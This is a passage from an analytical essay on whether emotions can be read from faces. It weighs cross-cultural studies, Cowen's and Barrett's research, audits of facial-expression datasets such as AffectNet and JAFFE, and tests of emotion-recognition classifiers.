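On the hardest trials, the Hadza still chose the expected face for fear 72% of the time and for anger 61%, both above chance. Participants with no schooling and little Swahili chose the expected face for fear an estimated 65% of the time, also above chance, but their estimates for anger (58%) and disgust (60%) could have been due to chance. This group had only 27 people, too few to rule out modest recognition of anger and disgust. Gendron and colleagues discount the result for fear because few participants had named fear in the first experiment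 and other small societies had not shown the same pattern. The first reason is weak if performance on the naming task depends on vocabulary.

Even among Americans, agreement depends on the method. Barrett has written that Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time when given a list, but that Americans produce it less than half the time without one. The Americans in the Hadza study did much better, at 73%, probably in part because the researchers had chosen photographs on which at least 75% of American raters had already agreed. Developers who discard images that annotators disagree about should see a similar increase in agreement.

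### The case for more than six emotions

In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), their reply to the 2019 review, Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner called for a longer list of emotions. They also argued that testing six emotions does not show what people can learn from facial expressions in general. In their view, expressions often blend several emotions, and researchers who look for six fixed faces will miss most of the information.

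Cowen's doctoral dissertation, also called *Mapping the passions* (2019), gives the argument in more detail. Someone who watches a supposedly frightening film without making the predicted face may have felt awe or embarrassment, interpreted the film differently, or expressed fear in another way. Cowen also doubts that free labelling measures recognition. A person who calls a green apple "a fruit" can still see that it is green, and a Hadza participant who says "crying" may likewise still see sadness.

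This is a good objection to drawing broad conclusions from six prototypes. It applies less well to the actors study, which covered 13 emotions and let raters choose several. The argument also needs an independent way to establish which emotion a person felt. Otherwise, researchers could explain away any unexpected face as a different emotion or a blend.

Cowen and Keltner propose more emotions than the basic emotion view does. In *Semantic Space Theory*, they and Jeffrey Brooks also reject that view's sharp boundaries between emotions, as well as the constructivist idea that emotions reduce to learned concepts and a few dimensions, such as valence and arousal. If they are right, a dataset that attaches one of seven words to each face discards much of what observers can see.

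### Six million videos and Barrett's objection

Cowen and colleagues tried to study expressions on a larger scale, in research that *Nature* published online in December 2020. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India gave 273,599 ratings of 186,744 short YouTube clips, or about one and a half per clip. The researchers used these ratings to train a neural network to label facial movements with 16 terms, such as "amusement", "pain" and "triumph".

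A second network identified the social context of three million other videos from 144 countries, using 653 categories such as weddings and weightlifting. The researchers then compared how often each expression occurred in each context across 12 regions of the world. The patterns were similar. For example, "amusement" was associated with practical jokes and "triumph" with sporting events. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Bownds (2020), all 12 regions shared 70% of the variance in these associations.

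The second network might have used people's faces to identify the context, which would have made the comparison circular. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with another three million videos, using only the videos' titles and descriptions to identify the context. The associations were slightly weaker but similar.

Barrett, who wrote a commentary accompanying the study, told Scientific American that using video and considering context was "absolutely a step forward", but that researchers must be careful "not to encode the beliefs of the human raters". The raters all came from one country, and they had to choose emotion words rather than descriptions such as "scowl". In a later essay, excerpted in Bownds (2024), Barrett cites the study as an example of AI that may apply emotion stereotypes "in stealth".

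Barrett's objection holds against anyone who takes the network's labels as evidence of feelings. The network learned which faces the raters called "triumph", and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. Cowen agrees, telling Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements".

The objection is weaker against the main finding. Even if the raters were wrong and the face they called "triumph" showed only physical effort, the network would still have applied the same rule to every video. If it found this face especially often at sporting events in all 12 regions, people in those regions were probably making similar faces at sporting events, whatever the faces meant.

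This reasoning assumes that the network responded to faces and not to their surroundings. If raters could see a stadium, they might have chosen "triumph" because of it. The network tracked faces, which should have limited how much it learned about the stadium, but lighting, camera angle or a sports helmet might still have influenced it. Checking the context from written descriptions does not remove this problem, because the descriptions would identify the same sporting events.

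Similar patterns across regions also don't imply that a face is a reliable sign. If the "triumph" face appeared in 6% of sports videos and 2% of other videos in every region, the pattern would be identical across regions, yet 94% of sports videos would not contain the face. The study's finding of cultural similarity is therefore compatible with the low reliability that Barrett's group found among the actors.

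The YouTube study by Cowen's group does not directly contradict the Himba and Hadza results. People who appear on YouTube have more access to one another's films and customs than people in remote villages do, and Bownds notes that Cowen's group limited its claim to the modern world. *Publication in iScience*, from Cowen's company Hume AI, reports a later study in which people from different cultures described expressions in their own languages. This addresses Barrett's complaint about using raters from one country, but their answers are still judgements of faces.

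### What a model learns from the labels

Barrett's group has a broader concern about supervised learning, in which researchers give an algorithm the categories and train it to predict them. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) compared it with unsupervised learning, which looks for groups without labels. They used brain scans, heart measurements and people's reports of their feelings, but no faces. Supervised models predicted the emotion labels better than chance from all three kinds of data. For the brain scans, accuracy was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing among three emotions. The unsupervised methods found groups that did not match the labels, and for half of the 16 people scanned they found only one group. Azari and colleagues leave open whether emotion words are a poor description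 of how the data are organised or the measurements were too noisy for the unsupervised methods to find real categories. Arbitrary labels would give chance accuracy on new data, so a supervised model's success shows that its labels have some connection with the data. It doesn't show that they are the best or most natural way to divide it.

With labelled faces, we can work out exactly what a perfectly trained model would learn. Suppose that 100 annotators look at the same face, and 55 choose "anger" and 45 "sadness". If the dataset keeps only the majority answer, the label is "anger" and the disagreement disappears. If it keeps all 100 answers, and the model gives anger a probability *q* and sadness 1 − *q*, the average error for this image is

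L = −[0.55 log *q* + 0.45 log(1 − *q*)].

This is smallest when *q* = 0.55. The model's ideal output is therefore the proportion of annotators who would choose "anger", which may differ from the probability that the person is angry. If the annotators had also read that the person had just lost a friend, more of them might have chosen "sadness", and the ideal output for the same face would have changed.

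## Spontaneous faces, dataset audits and tests of recognition models

The case against training on posed faces is that a model can learn to label every scowl as anger. If people often don't scowl when they are angry, and often scowl for other reasons, that model will do well on a test of posed scowls but badly on people in everyday life.

Le Mau and colleagues argue in their discussion that software relying on stereotyped faces may predict accurately "only if little expressive variability exists across instances of different categories". The faces of the actors they studied varied a good deal, so they warn of "practical and ethical problems in the deployment of these algorithms".

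The researchers did not train or test a recognition model. The abstract mentions machine learning because they used it to sort scenes and poses. Northeastern University went further than the study did in its headline, which ended "and neither can AI". The closest the researchers came to testing software was their abandoned attempt to code the actors' movements automatically.

Variety among angry faces and overlap between emotions cause different problems for a developer. Suppose that a share *s* of angry people make the stereotyped face, and that a model recognises anger in a proportion *a* of those people and *b* of the rest. Overall, it recognises anger in

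*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

of angry people. Let *a* be 0.95 and *b* be 0.10, to invent some numbers. If 90% of the angry faces in the test set are stereotyped, the model finds about 87% of them. If only 30% are, it finds about 36%. This can be fixed, at least in principle, because a developer can raise *b* by adding a wider range of angry faces to the training data.

Overlap is harder to fix. If 100 people make the same face, and 50 are angry, 30 are concentrating and 20 are in pain, the best guess from the face alone is "angry", which is wrong half the time. More photographs of that face would not change the proportions. The model would need other information, such as what the person is saying or what has just happened.

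### How often the predicted faces occur

Le Mau and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies (4,487 participants) that tested the basic emotion view by comparing people's faces with measures of their emotions. On average, people showed the predicted face in 22% of episodes of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. If *s* is 0.22, the invented model above would recognise about 29% of angry people.

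The meta-analysis also found an average correlation of 0.31 between the predicted face and the measured emotion, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation (0.31² ≈ 0.10). A correlation of this size might be useful for comparing large groups of people, but it is a poor basis for judging one job applicant.

KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* describes a November 2026 study led by Katie Hoemann, who also worked on the 2021 study, and Jeffrey Girard. Their team analysed hour-long recordings, made monthly, of what infants aged 6 to 17 months saw at home. The infants seldom saw a full face, and exact matches to the predicted configurations were rare. The configuration for happiness was the most common, but it appeared only 12% of the time that a full face was in view.

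This figure differs in kind from the 22%, because it does not show how often happy adults smiled. The adults may have been calm for most of the hour. Exact matching is also strict, and someone who smiles while talking may fail it because of the extra mouth movements. But the recordings suggest that a camera in a home would mostly record faces that match none of the prototypes.

A model with a fixed list of labels has to apply them even to such faces. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005 a program rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The figures add up to 100%, as they must when a program divides its rating among the emotions on its list.

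### A classifier that beat human judges

People's faces may carry information about what they feel even if they rarely make the predicted expressions. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025) looked for this information without deciding in advance which facial movements to expect. They showed 110 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel 150 short videos, chosen to evoke disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no particular emotion. The students' own reports matched the intended category 71% of the time.

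Three cameras filmed the students' faces as they watched. The researchers trained a classifier on 109 students, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each student. They also asked ten graduate students from their laboratory to guess the categories from a sample of the recordings. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Video category | Classifier correct | Human judges correct |
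|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 44.3% |
| Disgust | 40.9% | 44.3% |
| Fear | 39.8% | 19.1% |
| Amusement | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| Sexual desire | 59.5% | 17.3% |

The classifier averaged 43.65% and the judges about 32%. The classifier's whole advantage came from fear and sexual desire, which the judges could not recognise at all.

Two of the three cameras recorded infrared light, and one of those two measured heat. The classifier used signs of blood flow and skin temperature as well as any visible movement, and Simhon and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. They suspect that it relied on visible expressions for amusement and disgust, and on something else for fear and sexual desire. If so, their result gives companies that analyse faces through ordinary webcams little reason to expect similar results.

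The test was also easier than it looks. All the students watched the same videos, so even when the classifier was tested on a new student, it had already trained on other students' reactions to those videos. It may have learned how people respond to a particular video of a spider rather than how they look when they are afraid. To rule this out, the researchers would have to reserve some of the videos, as well as some of the students, for testing.

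Simhon and colleagues checked whether the classifier had merely picked up how pleasant and how stimulating the videos were, since some psychologists think that faces convey little more than this. The students' ratings of pleasantness and stimulation explained about 14% of the variation in the classifier's output, and their emotion labels explained 42%. The comparison somewhat favours the labels, because the researchers had trained the classifier on those categories, but 14% is still low enough to make the simplest version of the theory unlikely. The researchers acknowledge that this does not directly support the basic emotion view either. Fear and disgust could affect the face differently even if neither has a prototypical expression.

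### How much of the training data is posed

For their audit, Khan and Stinson sampled 381 labelled images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet images and 35.3% of the RAF-DB images to be posed, with a margin of sampling error of about five percentage points for each dataset.

No standard method exists for telling posed from spontaneous pictures, so the researchers made up their own rules. They counted a smile as genuine if the person had raised cheeks (action unit 6, or AU6), pulled-up lip corners (AU12) and parted lips (AU25), and as posed if AU6 was missing. For other faces, they looked for clues in the picture: a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, a single-colour background, or someone staring straight into the camera in bright artificial light.

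The rule for smiles is doubtful because people can raise their cheeks on purpose. Some of the actors in the 2021 study did so, and the rule would have classed any who also parted their lips as genuine. The other rules can miss a model posing in a sunny park and wrongly label as posed someone who really bursts into tears in front of a white wall. Khan and Stinson had no record of how the photographers took the pictures, so they could not measure how often their rules were wrong. Their significance test does not measure this either, because it only compares the result with a dataset that contains no posed images.

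The percentages also describe the samples more accurately than the full datasets, because Khan and Stinson took equal numbers of images for each label, although happy faces greatly outnumber all others in both collections. Suppose that half of a dataset's images were labelled happy, and that 60% of those were posed, compared with 40% of the images with each of seven other labels. Posed images would make up 50% of the dataset but only 42.5% of an equal sample. If happy faces were posed less often than the rest, the sample would instead overstate the share of posed images.

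None of this makes it likely that the true share is close to zero, and the audit is good evidence that "in the wild" is a misleading description. But the argument about training data depends on the faces being stereotyped. A posed face need not be stereotyped, as the actors showed, and a spontaneous one may be. A developer who searches the web for "angry face" could collect thousands of spontaneous scowls and miss everyone who was angry without scowling. The audit did not measure how much the faces varied within each label, which would test the argument more directly.

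### The dispute over JAFFE

JAFFE, the oldest dataset in Khan and Stinson's survey, contains only posed faces, and they vary considerably. Michael Lyons made it in 1996 with the psychologists Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, explains that the ten women pictured were volunteers from a psychology department in Japan. They were given a noun for each emotion and photographed themselves with a remote shutter while watching their reflections. Nobody coached them to copy a prototype, and the researchers kept nearly every picture.

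Sixty Japanese women then rated the pictures on six emotions. On average, the highest rating matched the requested emotion for 81% of the pictures, but for only 25% of the fear pictures. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants called one of the angry poses angry, compared with 34% of Americans.

Lyons wrote his article in anger at the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford, who had exhibited the pictures in Milan in 2019 without asking him. In their essay *Excavating AI*, they used JAFFE as their main example of a machine-learning training set. They wrote that it was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and thought it relied on the assumption that a woman's expression has a fixed relationship to her true emotional state.

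Lyons replies that his group made the JAFFE pictures to compare people's judgements of faces with a mathematical model based on the visual cortex. What the volunteers felt did not matter for this perception experiment. The pictures come with a written warning that the expressions are "always admixtures of different emotions". He adds that Barrett, whom Crawford and Paglen often cite against Ekman, distributes a set of posed faces herself. The pictures in her IASLab Face Set have emotion labels but not the ratings on several emotions that JAFFE provides.

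Barrett can do this without contradicting herself because the label counts as the right answer in training but not in an experiment on perception. In an experiment, it records which face the researcher asked for, and participants can disagree with it. The Hadza participants did, and the study's finding was that they disagreed.

However, people can use the same file for either purpose. Campolo argues in *Labels and Emotions* that psychology and machine learning fitted together so well because both already worked with facial images and emotion labels. Lyons's group shared JAFFE with other researchers, and to his surprise it became a common benchmark for classification programs. By 2007 he was publicly warning that a high score on such a benchmark was not the same as recognising emotion. Lyons is right about why JAFFE exists, but Crawford and Paglen's description fits much of what others did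 with it.

### Testing models on unfamiliar faces

One of those early programs shows how a test can overstate a model's accuracy. Zhengyou Zhang, a computer-vision researcher, trained a neural network on JAFFE and concluded that it had outperformed human observers. Lyons objected that photos of the same woman could appear in both the training and test sets. Zhang had also trained the network on the pose labels, which the human raters never saw. In a later study, Lyons matched the network's accuracy with a simple statistical model and found that accuracy was significantly lower on people who were not in the model's training data.

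Changing from one posed face to another was enough to cause that drop. Khan and Stinson write that models also do worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones, but they cite earlier research for this and leave the effect of posed training images for future work.

In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (2020), Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on 937 videos of six emotions, some posed and some spontaneous. Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, below that of human observers. The programs did worse on the spontaneous videos, though still better than chance.

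These programs are now old, and the posed and spontaneous videos came from different databases, so differences in filming may explain part of the gap. Spontaneous expressions may also be fainter or more ambiguous than posed ones, which would make them harder for any model to classify, whatever its training. Testing whether posed training images cause the gap would require training the same model twice, once on posed faces and once on an equal number of spontaneous faces, then testing both versions on people who had reported their feelings.

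Khan and Stinson tested their RAF-DB and AffectNet models for racial bias on unfamiliar pictures from FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs labelled by observed race. They examined a sample of the faces that the models had classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Among those observed as white, 23.4% were smiling and 32.7% were neutral, a total of 56%. Among those observed as Black, 33% were smiling and 51.2% were neutral, a total of 84%.

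Barrett would point out that a smiling person may be angry, so these answers are not necessarily wrong about feelings. But they are strange for models trained on thousands of smiles labelled "happy".

The difference between the groups is harder to interpret. Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model would produce the same share of smiling faces among its negative answers for every group. That holds only if people in every group were equally likely to be smiling. If a larger share of Black people than white people in FairFace were smiling, smiling faces would make up more of the negative answers for Black people even if the model treated both groups alike. Khan and Stinson needed to compare the share of smiling people in each group whom the models called negative.

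General vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text, might cope better with overlap between emotions because they can use the rest of the picture and any accompanying words. But much of their training text also consists of observers' descriptions of other people, so they could learn the same stereotypes from captions. A fair test would use pictures of people who had reported their feelings, with and without the surroundings, and measure how much the surroundings helped.

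EmoNet-Face, which the open-source AI group LAION and its collaborators released in 2025, uses computer-generated faces labeled by experts. It addresses two weaknesses of older datasets by covering 40 emotion categories instead of the usual six or seven and by including a balanced mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups rather than a narrow range of people.

AI-generated faces have the same problem as posed ones, and may make it worse. An actor can imagine the scene and respond in an unexpected way, but an image generator produces an "angry" face from whatever its training pictures associated with the word, which is likely to be close to the stereotype. Experts can correct a label if the face looks more frustrated than angry, but they can only judge its appearance, because there is no real person to ask what they felt.

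### Barrett on emotion-reading AI in 2026

In an essay on her website, Barrett accused technology companies of spending billions on devices "based on a scientific fallacy". Her most recent argument concerns researchers as much as companies. Many scientists had hoped machine learning would settle the dispute over how to classify emotions, and in November 2026 Northeastern Global News presented her explanation of why it has not.

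Barrett and her colleagues made the argument in an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), they reviewed machine-learning studies by researchers who believe in universal expressions and by those who share Barrett's view. They concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers put in. They think AI would become more reliable if researchers tested the same varied data under different theories and included voice, words and context.

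Barrett's group has tried something similar with brain scans. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from a study that had linked brain patterns to 34 emotion categories. When they made fewer assumptions about how the data were organised, they found large differences between individuals but not the original links. Their warning about starting assumptions also applies to their own analysis, because they started from Barrett's theory, which predicts such variation.

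The phrase "only reproduced" is too strong if it covers every model, because the classifier that Simhon and colleagues trained could have scored 20% on new people but did not. Barrett's proposal to test rival theories on the same data is still a good one.

Barrett and her colleagues also worry about how people use such readings. InternetUA gives the example of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes were signs of guilt. Barrett and her colleagues' conclusion that nobody can determine guilt or feelings from a face helped stop the execution in 2022, although an appeals court declined to overturn the verdict in 2026. The ranger used no software, but employers and therapists now use programs that make similar inferences.
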